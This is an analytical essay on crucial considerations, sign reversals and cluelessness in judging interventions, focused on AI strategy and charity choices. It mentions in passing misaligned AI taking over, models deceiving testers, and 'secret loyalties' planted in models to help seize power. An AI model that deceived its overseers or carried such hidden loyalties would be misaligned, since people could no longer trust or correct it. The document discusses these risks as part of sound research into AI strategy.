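Some steps in a chain only add a fact, such as the military uses of nanotechnology or the number of people an election affects. A newly noticed harm lowers the intervention's estimated value, but it reverses the verdict only if it is larger than the net benefit estimated so far. Stated without numbers, the objection "but it could be used for weapons" sounds equally decisive whether the harm is a tenth of that benefit or ten times as large.

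Other steps change what we compare the action with. Examples are the claim that someone else will build the technology, the existing lead, and the value of a voter's time. These steps can reverse a verdict without adding any new harm or benefit. The third nanotechnology step does this if rivals are likely enough to go ahead.

A step about other people's reactions matters more when more people react or when they react more strongly. The friends' reactions in the voting example probably matter little. If a scientific community stops listening, that might matter more than the funding decision, especially if the decision was never going to change.

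Doubts about the reasoner's own reliability are a reason to be less sure of every estimate, including the ones behind the newest reversal, but they don't by themselves show that the opposite verdict is right. Only the voting ladder includes such doubts, even though the nanotechnology ladder's forecasts are much harder to make.

A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of Bostrom's talk compared the problem to playing slot machines. If each machine's payout is independent of the others, a player can look for the best machine and keep using it. With crucial considerations, one machine's payout may depend on what happens at another, and can even turn from a gain into a loss. The voting formula has both independent and interacting terms. The costs and social effects are added separately, but r multiplies the stakes, so if r fell below 50 per cent, a more important election would make voting more harmful.

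### Stopping early and looking for signposts

Bostrom stopped the voting ladder at its tenth step only because he "ran out of steam". He saw no clear reason to think that either ladder had reached its end, and asked how much anyone should trust the conclusion they happen to be standing on. A chess program also has to stop before the end of the game, but it then scores the whole position. Somebody who takes the verdict of the last argument on a ladder is doing something more like judging a chess game by who has just captured a piece. (Strong programs such as Stockfish avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange for this reason.)

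The weights in a chess score are based on many past games, but no one has seen the outcome of a transition to superintelligence. Bostrom's signposts, easily recognised quantities that he wanted more or less of, are a tentative substitute. Instead of working through a new chain of arguments for each proposal, an assessor could ask whether it would, for example, speed up computer hardware or give the leading AI project a longer lead.

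Bostrom wanted slower hardware progress because faster computers would probably bring AI sooner and might let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. He wanted the leading project to be years ahead so that it could slow down at the end and add safety measures. He was less sure about preventing medium-sized catastrophes, because one might lead people to adopt better safeguards but might also cause civilisation to collapse.

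Whether these quantities are positive or negative depends on further judgements. *Superintelligence 27*, from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists several for whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Promoting emulation looks better to someone who doubts that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI, and worse to someone who fears a second dangerous transition from emulations to AI. It also says that someone whose moral concern is for people already alive would favour faster development, since advanced technology might save those people from dying.

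Bostrom's most mundane example is a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so colleagues don't have to type in every address. The list saves everyone time and costs almost nothing. But apart from a very small contribution to economic growth, its main effect might be to advance AI, in which case the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation. The effect on AI would be minute, but so are the list's other effects, so we can't dismiss it as too small to determine whether the list is good or bad overall.

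## Whether repeated reversals settle down

Suppose someone adds up the considerations for and against an intervention one at a time, and their values are +4, −6, +5 and −7. The running totals are 4, −2, 3 and −4, so every new consideration reverses the verdict. If the values are +8, −4, +2 and −1, the totals are 8, 4, 6 and 5, and the verdict never changes even though the considerations still alternate in direction. The verdict keeps reversing in the first sequence because each new consideration outweighs the total before it. Bostrom's ladders about voting and nanotechnology give the direction of each consideration but not its size, so we can't tell from them which kind of sequence we are in.

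Shrinking steps help, but they don't guarantee that the sign will settle. With steps of +4, −3, −2 and +1.5, the totals are 4, 1, −1 and 0.5, so the sign changes twice even though each step is smaller than the one before. The sign is settled once the remaining steps, taken together, are too small to outweigh the current total. In the second example, if every step after the −1 step is at most half the size of its predecessor, those later steps add up to at most 1, so the total of 5 will stay positive.

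A verdict can also keep reversing forever while the total converges. For example, steps of +4, −6, +3 and −1.5 give totals of 4, −2, 1 and −0.5. If the pattern continues, the total keeps changing sign but approaches zero, so the sign matters less and less.

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom advised that anyone who expects more crucial considerations should assume that changes in expected value are probably smaller than they appear. A utilitarian who meets an argument with radical implications will want to revise everything at once, but someone who has seen such arguments appear repeatedly should revise by less. If the current estimate is +5 and a new argument seems to be worth −12, the total at face value is −7. If earlier arguments of this kind lost half their force once people had thought of replies, the total should be −1, and if they lost two thirds, it should be +1. The size of the discount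 can therefore determine whether the total is positive or negative, and nobody has measured how large it should be. Bostrom's slides connect the advice with "quiescence search", the technique that keeps a chess program from stopping its analysis in the middle of an exchange.

### Reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them

All this assumes that each consideration comes with a number. Philosophers who write about cluelessness doubt that it does.

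In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about remote consequences. In the easier kind, the possibilities on each side match. Helping an old lady across the road might eventually lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might walking past her, and any story about one has an equally plausible counterpart about the other. Greaves thinks we can let these possibilities cancel out. In the harder kind, which she called complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that an action's remote effects are better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they are worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is distributing malaria nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments don't match each other as the stories about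 the old lady do, so we can't assume that they balance.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, applies this to a donor choosing between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for critically ill children, at about $7,500 each. The nets do far more good directly, but Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good still need not prefer them, because the indirect effects are probably much larger and we can't say which charity's are better.

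He represents the donor's state of mind by a set of probability functions instead of just one, and applies what decision theorists call the maximality rule. Under this rule, the donor prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value according to every function in the set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donation for nets does 10 units of direct good and has population effects worth either +100 or −100, while a wish is worth 1 unit and has no such effects. If p is the probability that the population effects are good, the nets are worth

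10 + 100p − 100(1 − p).

The nets are worth 30 when p is 60 per cent and −10 when p is 40 per cent. A donor whose set includes both figures doesn't prefer either charity, but doesn't regard them as equally good. If the lowest figure in the set were 46 per cent, the nets would be worth at least 2 and the donor should choose them. Whether the donor is clueless therefore depends on a difference of a few percentage points in the lowest figure.

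One of the complaints in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) is that under the maximality rule, a single probability function can block a comparison, even when the donor finds it much less plausible than the rest. Sets of probability functions can also be very hard to shift. If a coin has an unknown bias and the set includes every probability of heads between 0 and 1, the set stays as wide as it was however often we flip the coin. This is because, for any run of results, it contains functions so resistant to evidence that their updated probabilities still span almost the whole range. We will only ever get weak evidence on a question like whether a larger population makes the future more dangerous, so a few such functions would leave the donor permanently clueless about it.

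Lewis thinks the donor should make a single best guess and admit that it is fragile, meaning that more thought would probably change it. Complex cluelessness then becomes a reason to investigate. He supports this with evidence from forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10 per cent chance that, within about a year, another EU member state would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro, though he knew almost nothing about the politics of 27 countries. None did, so his Brier score, which adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", was 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Across all his forecasts he averaged about 0.23, while the median forecaster on the same questions averaged about 0.32 and someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.5. People who put a number on an unclear political question therefore do better than chance. The other side denies that they would also do better than chance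 on the far future.

### The unawareness argument

Mogensen's donor knows what the possible effects are, but Anthony DiGiovanni's argument starts from unawareness, meaning that some possible consequences haven't occurred to us and we have only a rough idea of others. He set out the argument in a series of posts in 2025 and restated it in June 2026 with three premises.

1. The normative premise: to prefer one action to another for the sake of the impartial good, we have to expect, in some sense, that an idealised version of ourselves who could add up all the consequences would give it the higher expected value.
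2. The conceptual premise: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting that idealised self to rank either action higher, or to rank them equal.
3. The empirical premise: our understanding of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that the impartial good gives us no reason, on balance, to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters or that people should do nothing, since inaction has unknown consequences too. Honesty, compassion and other values can still guide a choice. (Bostrom suggested something similar for a person who is partly an egoist and partly an altruist: while the altruistic side is stuck on a deliberation ladder, give the egoistic side more say.)

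The main technical argument comes from DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). A hypothesis such as "misaligned superintelligence takes over" covers very different worlds. In one, the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips, and in another it leaves humans 1 per cent of the reachable universe. One probability distribution might put 80 per cent on the first world and 20 per cent on the second, while another reverses the figures. If we value the two worlds at 0 and 10, the hypothesis is worth 2 on the first distribution and 8 on the second. DiGiovanni keeps both answers because he thinks nothing in our evidence singles out a correct figure, so the range from 2 to 8 is not a margin of error around one.

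He then compares strategies one distribution at a time, as the maximality rule requires. Two strategies can be comparable even if their ranges overlap. For example, if one is worth 2 and 8 on the two distributions and the other is worth 1 and 7, the first is better on both.

DiGiovanni's example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they have aims their makers didn't intend. He estimates that such research could lower the probability that AI permanently takes over by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1, for instance by making companies complacent or speeding up AI progress. The other quantities in his model have similar ranges, and the total is positive for some choices of values and negative for others. DiGiovanni says that he made the numbers up and has no reason to make the ranges narrower. But when the inputs range from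 negative to positive, the total is likely to do so too. The example therefore shows how the method works, but ranges this wide need a separate justification.

Part of the problem comes from how people think of considerations. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds learns that public sympathy for AI systems could help misaligned ones take over. Whether this should make the campaigner more pessimistic about possibilities nobody has thought of yet, and by how much, depends on how good and bad possibilities come to our attention. DiGiovanni points out that we notice what happens to interest us or our friends, and that a bias toward action may favour hypotheses on which acting looks good. We don't know the net direction of these biases, and he denies that this entitles us to treat them as cancelling out. He also argues that dividing the future into finer categories doesn't solve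 the problem, because every category we can handle still contains worlds of very different value.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who defend longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most), disagree with DiGiovanni about how wide the ranges should be. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set would contain a function on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. He replies that they underestimate how badly such work could backfire. Both sides can accept the same method of using sets and ranges and still reach opposite conclusions, because they judge the dangers differently.

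### The dispute over past reversals

Greaves and MacAskill also gave one of the best-known examples for the other side. They imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have had no idea how much good science could do. Those longtermists might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. If people then were so wrong about how to improve the distant future, we may be too.

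The inference from past sign reversals to further ones not yet discovered is a pessimistic induction, and Bostrom's slides listed a "pessimistic metainduction" in 2014 among the areas where crucial considerations might remain. Some simple arithmetic shows how much it could prove. Suppose each further consideration has the same chance q of reversing the verdict, independently of the others. After n considerations, the probability that the verdict is the same as today's is

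(1 + (1 − 2q)ⁿ) / 2.

With five considerations to come and q at 30 per cent, this is 50.5 per cent, and today's verdict is hardly better than a coin toss. With q at 5 per cent it is 80 per cent. If q starts at 30 per cent and halves each time, a similar calculation gives 61 per cent. As long as q is below a half, the probability stays above 50 per cent, so an induction of this kind can wear down our confidence in a verdict but can't support doing the opposite. (DiGiovanni wouldn't accept even the 50 per cent, since he thinks no single number is justified.)

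We need to know the rate of past reversals and whether it is falling. People have listed reversals without counting the considerations that changed nothing, so there is no rate to extrapolate. Such a rate is easier to estimate in medicine and social policy, which have large collections of trials.

The list of reversals is itself disputed. Ben West, a long-standing member of the effective altruism movement, proposed the strict test for a clear reversal, which requires narrow estimates on opposite sides of zero. He put it to DiGiovanni in July 2026 during an AMA ("ask me anything") on the EA Forum. The clearest case West could think of was the rescue of a drowning boy who grew up to be Hitler. Mogensen also tells this story, with a future priest named Johann Kühberger as the rescuer. But this is bad luck, as in the old-lady example, because no argument available at the time could have changed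 the verdict on the rescue.

DiGiovanni thought the test too strict. If a new consideration moves someone from a very uncertain positive estimate to a very uncertain negative one, the first verdict evidently wasn't robust, which is some evidence about whether present verdicts are. The best example he could offer of a switch between confident, opposite verdicts was campaigns against eating beef. People who give up beef often eat more chicken instead, and it takes far more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat, so the campaigns may increase the number of animals in factory farms. He guessed that many animal advocates had been confident such campaigns were good until they learned this, and then became confident they were bad.

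In the thread *What’s the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, West answered that people had long known about these dangers. He thought he had read about the chicken problem in a 2007 post. DiGiovanni had also cited early warnings about advanced AI, because the warnings may have attracted people to build it. But Bostrom had coined the phrase "attention hazard" for this kind of danger in 2011, and in 2015 someone at a conference told West that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, was doing net harm for that reason. So West thought people had misjudged the size of a known risk. He also felt that effective altruists used to talk a lot about crucial considerations but had mostly stopped, and that current discussions were more precise versions of those from 2016.

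DiGiovanni replied that many of these were cases of "coarse awareness", in which people knew vaguely that their work might backfire but gave the danger too little weight because they hadn't seen the specific ways it could happen. Including such cases makes examples much easier to find, since almost any underestimated risk qualifies, but it also makes them weaker evidence for entirely new considerations. Still, for someone deciding whether to fund a project, it hardly matters whether a reversal comes from a new idea or from an old one that turns out to be bigger than expected.

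Another reader suggested looking much further back than the short history of effective altruism. The reader's example was gunpowder, developed by people who were seeking immortality and could hardly have imagined modern warfare. West found such examples less convincing than they first appear, because studies of how much historical events still affect the present generally find weaker effects than one might imagine. He agreed that failing to find past reversals doesn't rule out future ones.

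### West's bound

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) offers a way to calculate how worried we should be. Someone who knows that people replace beef with chicken, and that chicken involves more animals, already has the facts needed to doubt the campaign against beef. Hearing the argument gives them the result of a calculation they hadn't done. West proposes treating unawareness in general this way, as a shortage of thinking time.

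West assumes that the estimates a person makes while thinking about how much better one action is than another form a martingale, which means that the best forecast of any later estimate is the present one. If you can foresee that more thought will lower your estimate, you should lower it now. Bostrom's discount on new arguments is one such correction, and someone who has applied it fully has no reason to expect the estimate to rise or fall. People whose estimates nearly always fall as they think longer don't satisfy the assumption.

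Let R be the expected total of the squares of all future changes. Since no change can be predicted from the ones before it, R is also the variance of the final verdict around v. The probability that unlimited reflection would reverse the sign then satisfies

P(flip) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R).

This is Cantelli's inequality. To prove it, let v be positive and let X be the final verdict minus v. The average of X is zero, and the average of X² is R. A reversal requires X to be −v or lower, in which case (t − X)² is at least (v + t)² for any positive number t. The average of (t − X)² over all outcomes is t² + R, so the probability of a reversal is at most (t² + R)/(v + t)². This limit is lowest when t = R/v, where it equals R/(R + v²), the formula above.

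With v = 2 and R = 4, the bound is 1/(1 + 4/4), or 50 per cent. With v = 6 and the same R, it is 1/(1 + 36/4), or 10 per cent. These upper limits hold for any distribution of future changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, the probabilities would be about 16 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

The bound is much lower for the first of the two sequences at the start of this section than for the second. Suppose the steps after +8, −4, +2 and −1 keep halving in size but their directions are unpredictable. R is then ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or ⅓, and with a total of 5 the bound is about 1.3 per cent. After +4, −6, +5 and −7 the total is −4. If only two more steps of about 6 are to come, R is 72 and the bound is 82 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring.

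So nearly everything depends on R, which West suggests estimating with a "stick-breaking" model. Each consideration breaks a piece off a stick, and R depends on how much of the stick is left. An unexpectedly large change pushes the estimate of R back up. The model assumes that people meet the biggest considerations first, which West calls his key controversial claim. Someone choosing between two AI safety projects will think early on about how soon each could finish, and only much later about which one seems cooler to their friend Bob. If Bob becomes a powerful politician, his opinion may turn out to have been the most important consideration. West accepts this and claims only that people can tell which considerations will matter most in their own view, so the bound concerns whether a person's judgement is stable, not whether it is correct.

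West offers chess as proof that the approach can work in practice. A beginner may see that a bishop can win a pawn but miss that a pin elsewhere on the board makes the capture a blunder. The chess program Stockfish sets its search time partly by how often its preferred move has changed, and searches longer after more changes. This is a sensible response to a pessimistic induction. In his example, Stockfish switches from a knight move to a bishop move in the sixteenth round of its search, so it keeps searching. It switches back in the eighteenth round, and when the knight move is still on top in the twentieth, it stops and plays it.

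A commenter named Pedro Afonso objected that chess programs have good rules of thumb because their makers tuned them on huge numbers of games, and that these rules can fail badly in positions unlike those games. West replied that Cantelli's inequality needs no assumption about the distribution, but conceded that estimating R does. This is a large concession because the bound depends heavily on R. With v = 6, the bound is 10 per cent if R is 4. If future changes are typically three times as large as the reasoner thinks, R is 36 and the bound is 50 per cent. Chess programmers can test their estimate of such a quantity by seeing which version of the program wins more games, but nobody can do this for the long-term future.

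The formula also needs a single value of v. West writes "We clearly know v", but DiGiovanni thinks we don't. Someone whose estimate is a range from −2 to 8 can't put it into the formula, and narrowing the range to one number assumes that the conceptual premise is false. West has shown only that unawareness gives people who already make single best guesses no special reason to stop. They still have to worry about new evidence as well as new arguments. West thinks the most convincing historical reversals came from facts that people didn't have when they decided, and R doesn't include such changes.

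### Acting in order to find out

West's reasoner only thinks, but people also learn by trying things. *The Learning Trap* (2026) reports simulations of agents who don't know whether their actions help or harm. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay, and a software engineer submitted it to the EA Forum.

In the first simulation, an agent chooses at each of 500 steps between a safe option worth zero and ten interventions, about half of them harmful. It gets noisy feedback on whatever it tries. An agent with ordinary single probabilities earned about 661 on average over 300 runs. A second agent had a wide set of probabilities and acted only when an intervention looked good on every one of them. It always chose the safe option, so it learned nothing and earned nothing. A third agent had the same set but picked at random among the options it couldn't rank. It earned about 670 and had narrowed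 its eleven options down to one by the end. Here, being unable to rank the options lowered earnings only when the agent responded by not acting.

In the second simulation, the agent makes a single choice and never learns the outcome. A best guess did no better than a coin flip over 200,000 trials. The essay accepts that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

The third model compares staying in a familiar field, worth 1 per step, with entering an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the new field is worth 2 per step. Otherwise, the agent loses 50 units once and goes back. Over T steps, entering is better if p is greater than about 51/(T + 51), which is 84 per cent for 10 steps, 34 per cent for 100 and 9 per cent for 500. An agent that knows only that p is between 15 and 90 per cent should therefore enter if it has 500 steps left, because the whole range is above the 9 per cent threshold.

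DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction, so the first simulation does not count against his view. He also objected that discovering some new considerations is far from discovering all those that determine whether an action is good, and that nobody knows how large T is. The engineer answered that they disagreed mainly about how clueless people are and how hard it is to become less so, and asked what could happen tomorrow that would change DiGiovanni's mind.

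The model also assumes that the agent survives its mistakes. If entering the wrong field were fatal, a failed attempt would forfeit all T steps instead of 50 units, and entering would be worthwhile only if p were above 50 per cent, however long the horizon. This version seems more relevant to an AI intervention that might contribute to an irreversible catastrophe, while the original fits small projects whose results come back quickly.

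West's essay and the simulations were among 76 entries in a competition that the EA Forum held in August 2026 for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and the researcher Jesse Clifton, reported that the entries had not significantly changed their minds. They awarded a first prize of $2,500 and second prizes of $1,500, but not the prize of up to $50,000 reserved for an exceptional entry. All three had helped develop the case for cluelessness, so their verdict is weaker evidence about the critiques' merits than an independent panel's would have been.

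The judges saw promise in some of the winning ideas. One essay criticized the maximality rule because it permits options that aren't the best on any probability function, a drawback Mogensen acknowledged in 2019. Suppose one action is worth 10 on one function and −10 on another, a second action is worth −10 and 10, and a third is worth −1 on both. The rule permits the third, because neither of the others beats it on both functions. But tossing a coin between the first two is worth 0 on both, which is better than −1. Some choices are therefore unjustified even for someone who can't rank the rest. One judge called the argument neat but thought being best on a single function gives an action very weak support, since the same action may look terrible on another.

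Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the yes-or-no rule with degrees. One measure divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Comparing the charity project whose value could be anywhere from −2 to 8.5 with doing nothing gives 3.25/5.25, or about 0.62 in favour of going ahead. A small change to the end of a range then changes the answer slightly instead of removing it entirely. One judge's main worry was that the ends of such ranges are so fuzzy that we couldn't determine the degree in practice either. Another was unsure how to understand degrees here, because whether to prefer one action to another seems to be a yes-or-no question.

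## Why AI strategy may be unusually prone to reversals

A pessimistic induction is stronger in a field where reversals are common. Some people who have worked on AI strategy for years think theirs is such a field, and have suggested reasons why. They rely on experience and argument, since nobody has counted the reversals. Surveys of experts provide a partial check, because if AI interventions are unusually hard to assess, informed people should often disagree about which ones do harm.

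### Bostrom's four explanations

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom asked why crucial considerations seem to trouble utilitarians more than people with ordinary aims, such as a healthy family and a successful career. He offered four possible reasons. They concern anyone trying to improve the whole future, but each can be tested against the case of AI.

One reason is that people have little experience of what AI strategy deals with. Billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives and have had plenty of feedback, so they already know basic considerations such as the need to eat. Utilitarians care mostly about things no one has experienced, such as very advanced civilisations and the next billion years. AI strategy has a similar problem, since nobody has been through a transition to superintelligence, but the problem is smaller than it was in 2014. In October 2025, Holden Karnofsky pointed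 out that researchers had already had two and a half years to study systems that were capable enough to show early versions of the dangerous behaviour, but not capable enough to take over. He was speaking in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on high-impact careers.

Another reason is that the goal itself is unclear. Bostrom's example was the difficulty of applying utilitarianism to a universe that might be infinite. In AI, there is doubt even about the more basic question of who should be in control. Karnofsky has wondered whether successful alignment might leave humans, an "intellectually unsophisticated" species, in charge of the universe forever. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which covers 59 attendees of a 2026 meeting on existential risk, reports similar doubts. Asked for the probability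 of extinction or "permanent human disempowerment", one respondent declined to count a future in which humans deliberately hand over to AI successors that share many of their values. Someone who would welcome that future could think it harmful to guarantee human control, which others see as the whole purpose of the work.

Bostrom also suggested that we may be near a turning point in history, close enough to make out its rough shape but too far away to see what to do about it. The people at the 2026 meeting thought a turning point was near. In February of that year, their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward spending less. So a change in one forecast could change someone's advice. If Bostrom is right, it should get easier to see what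 to do as the turning point approaches, but there will also be less time to do it.

His last explanation is that people have only recently found the intellectual tools for this kind of inquiry and are still making the easy discoveries. If so, new crucial considerations should eventually become rarer. West's impression that effective altruists have mostly stopped talking about them fits this prediction. Karnofsky, however, says that whenever he returns to an intervention, he has new thoughts about whether it is good or bad.

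### The comparison with global health

Karnofsky has worked in both fields he compares, first as a co-founder of GiveWell and now at Anthropic. When interviewer Rob Wiblin asked whether AI was especially prone to accidental harm, Karnofsky gave two reasons, only one of them specific to AI.

One reason, according to Karnofsky, is that AI has opposed coalitions. In global health, he said, nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, and although some people would give this a lower priority, they aren't working against it. In AI, "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite" of whatever you are trying to do. This makes it easier to turn someone against you, and Karnofsky had heard many stories of people who did great safety work but badly annoyed one particular person.

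Some efforts must also be mistaken because coalitions are working against each other. If one group is trying to concentrate AI development in fewer hands and another is trying to spread it more widely, they can't both be improving matters. If they are equally effective, about half of their combined effort is going in the wrong direction.

Karnofsky thinks this problem affects nearly all work on AI. Most measures that affect policy centralise or decentralise power, and he doesn't know which is better, so he thinks such a measure has close to a 50 per cent chance of doing harm. Most other AI work affects policy too. Alignment research, for example, influences what lawmakers think is possible. He doesn't think people can avoid the problem by giving a government new powers and letting it decide later how to use them, because no one knows who will be in office by then.

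A safety technique's uncertain effect on centralisation cannot reverse the technique's value if that effect is smaller than the direct benefit. Suppose the technique does 10 units of direct good and its effect on centralisation is worth either +3 or −3. The total is 13 or 7, so the technique is worth having either way. The chance of net harm approaches 50 per cent only when the uncertain effect is much larger than the direct one.

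Karnofsky said the bigger problem was the standard used to judge actions. People who go into AI safety often want to improve the next several billion years, and anyone who judges an action by its effects on everyone who will ever live has almost no idea whether it is good. He thinks bed nets would also come out "very close to 50/50" by that standard, much as Greaves and Mogensen argued. Much of the apparent difference between the fields may therefore come from judging bed nets by the children they save and AI safety by its effects on the whole future.

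The odds look better over a shorter horizon. Wiblin guessed that in 20 to 50 years, work on alignment, security and understanding the insides of AI models will look more likely to have helped than hurt, by perhaps 60 to 40, though most of it will probably have made no difference. Karnofsky agreed that such odds are more reasonable for a narrower aim, but he thought even 51 to 49 was too optimistic for the long run. If a project will do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, its expected value is 20 at odds of 60 to 40, but only 2 at 51 to 49. Karnofsky thinks AI is probably the most important cause to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, partly because the long-run odds are so close to even.

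Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI safety would be only 51 per cent likely to help. Karnofsky replied that it would probably do better than that, because noise falls as the sample grows. If each project independently has a 51 per cent chance of doing good, and all the effects are the same size, the chance that the good projects outnumber the harmful ones is about 58 per cent for 101 projects, 74 per cent for 1,001 and 98 per cent for 10,001. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because if all the projects depend on the same mistaken belief, for instance that human control is desirable, they will all be harmful.

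### Losing control or concentrating power

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described one trade-off in an interview with 80,000 Hours published in November 2025. Some people who fear losing control of AI would like only a few organisations to build it, because two developers can coordinate more easily than ten and are easier to regulate. But if this succeeds, those few will have sole control of a very powerful technology, and Toner thinks that small, very powerful groups have generally been bad for everyone else. Spreading the technology widely makes domination by a small group less likely, but it also makes dangerous development harder to prevent.

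Wiblin, the interviewer, said that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. That difference is enough to reverse their advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing scheme would halve the chance of losing control but add 5 percentage points to the chance that a small group seizes power, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who starts at 1 in 2 would favor the scheme because it removes 25 percentage points of risk, while someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 would oppose it because it removes only 0.05.

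| Chance of losing control without the scheme | Risk removed (points) | Risk added (points) | Change in total risk (points) | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5 | +4.95 | Reject the scheme |
| 1% | 0.5 | 5 | +4.5 | Reject the scheme |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 25% | 12.5 | 5 | −7.5 | Adopt the scheme |
| 50% | 25 | 5 | −20 | Adopt the scheme |

If the scheme removes a fraction r of the chance of losing control and adds c to the risk of a seizure of power, it is worth adopting when the original chance is above c/r. The threshold here is 5/0.5, or 10 per cent. It falls to 2 per cent if the scheme adds only 1 point of risk, and rises to 50 per cent if the scheme removes only a tenth of the chance of losing control. People who agree on the original chance of losing control can therefore disagree about adopting the scheme if their estimates of r or c differ.

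People's estimates are also hard to bring together. Wiblin said that discussion sometimes leads to some convergence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI experts read articles about safety. They became slightly more concerned at most, and the data were too weak to show that the reading had any effect.

Toner thinks both dangers could be serious, and that neither concentrating AI as much as possible nor spreading it as widely as possible is the answer. She favours measures that help across many futures, such as making companies disclose more, building up technical expertise in government, strengthening defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and funding research into how AI systems work. If a measure makes losing control less likely and doesn't help anyone seize power, it lowers the total risk in every row of the table.

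Wiblin thinks most technical safety research is like this. His example is inspecting models for hidden goals, which could expose both an aim that arose by accident and a "secret loyalty" that someone planted to seize power. In the conversation with Karnofsky, though, he suggested that a group might use better alignment to seize power. A tool for finding secret loyalties would presumably also let whoever planted one check that it had taken hold.

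### Rivals, dual-use research and missing feedback

On Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder, the argument that somebody else would build the technology anyway reversed the verdict. The behaviour of rivals can also reverse the value of AI security work. Wiblin described a proposal from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, in which the United States and China avoid a race because each fears that the other has sabotaged its AI. Protecting models against sabotage would then remove a reason for restraint. Karnofsky thought it very possible that both sides would race anyway, each afraid that the other was about to take that risk, in which case the protection would be useful. Whether the protection helps depends on how much risk the two governments will accept, which is hard to know in advance.

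In another of Karnofsky's examples, what rivals do affects only the size of the benefit. If ten companies have similar models and three of them make theirs impossible to steal, a foreign government will steal from one of the other seven, so the three achieve very little. If those three protect their models against tampering instead, the world has three AI systems it can trust, whatever happens to the rest.

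Rivals also play a large role in formal models of technology races. Paolo Bova summarised several such models in a comment on Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*. In most of them, competition can destroy most of the value of the future in the worst cases, and developers may cut corners on safety even when they bear much of the risk themselves. Rivals respond to one another in business and war too, so rivalry alone can't make AI unusual.

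Dual-use research produces results that people can use for both protection and harm. Alignment research is an example, because of the conflict with misuse risk that Yum describes. Keeping dangerous capabilities secret helps only for a while. Toner points out that the computing power needed to reproduce a capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it, so restrictions would have to be very invasive to keep working. She recommends using the delay, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare society for when the capability is widely available. Wiblin replies that defending against engineered pandemics might be too hard, in which case relying on the buffer would look like a mistake in hindsight. They disagree more about what people could achieve during the delay than about how fast capabilities spread.

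A malaria programme can count deaths every year and change course if they rise. AI researchers can measure how often a model deceives its testers, but they ultimately care whether the arrival of far more capable AI goes well. This arrival may happen only once, and they may learn the outcome too late to correct anything. Without earlier feedback, people can go on believing that a harmful intervention is good, or that a good one is harmful. Reversals in AI strategy therefore usually come from new arguments rather than results.

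### Do experts disagree about direction or about size?

Disagreeing about whether an intervention does good or harm is different from disagreeing about how much good it does. In the comments on the polls by Brazilek and colleagues, one reader called research on controlling AI a waste of time, which implies that its value is close to zero. Another preferred control to an incomplete solution to alignment because the incomplete solution could backfire and do more harm than good.

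In large surveys, respondents mostly agree on whether an action helps or harms, at least for broad categories of action. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated how severe 24 risks would be by 2030, first with no further precautions and then with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and companies. Average severity was lower in the second case for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The average probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and from 18 to 11 per cent for the concentration of power, although one might have expected the trade-off that Toner describes to raise the latter.

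That result is weaker evidence about the trade-off than it seems. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts vague, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about. One may have pictured strict licensing while rating misaligned AI, and another may have pictured breaking up large companies while rating the concentration of power. Both could be right about their own policy even if each policy would make the other risk worse. And since the scenario was about "cost-effective" efforts to reduce risk, few experts would have imagined a policy they expected to backfire.

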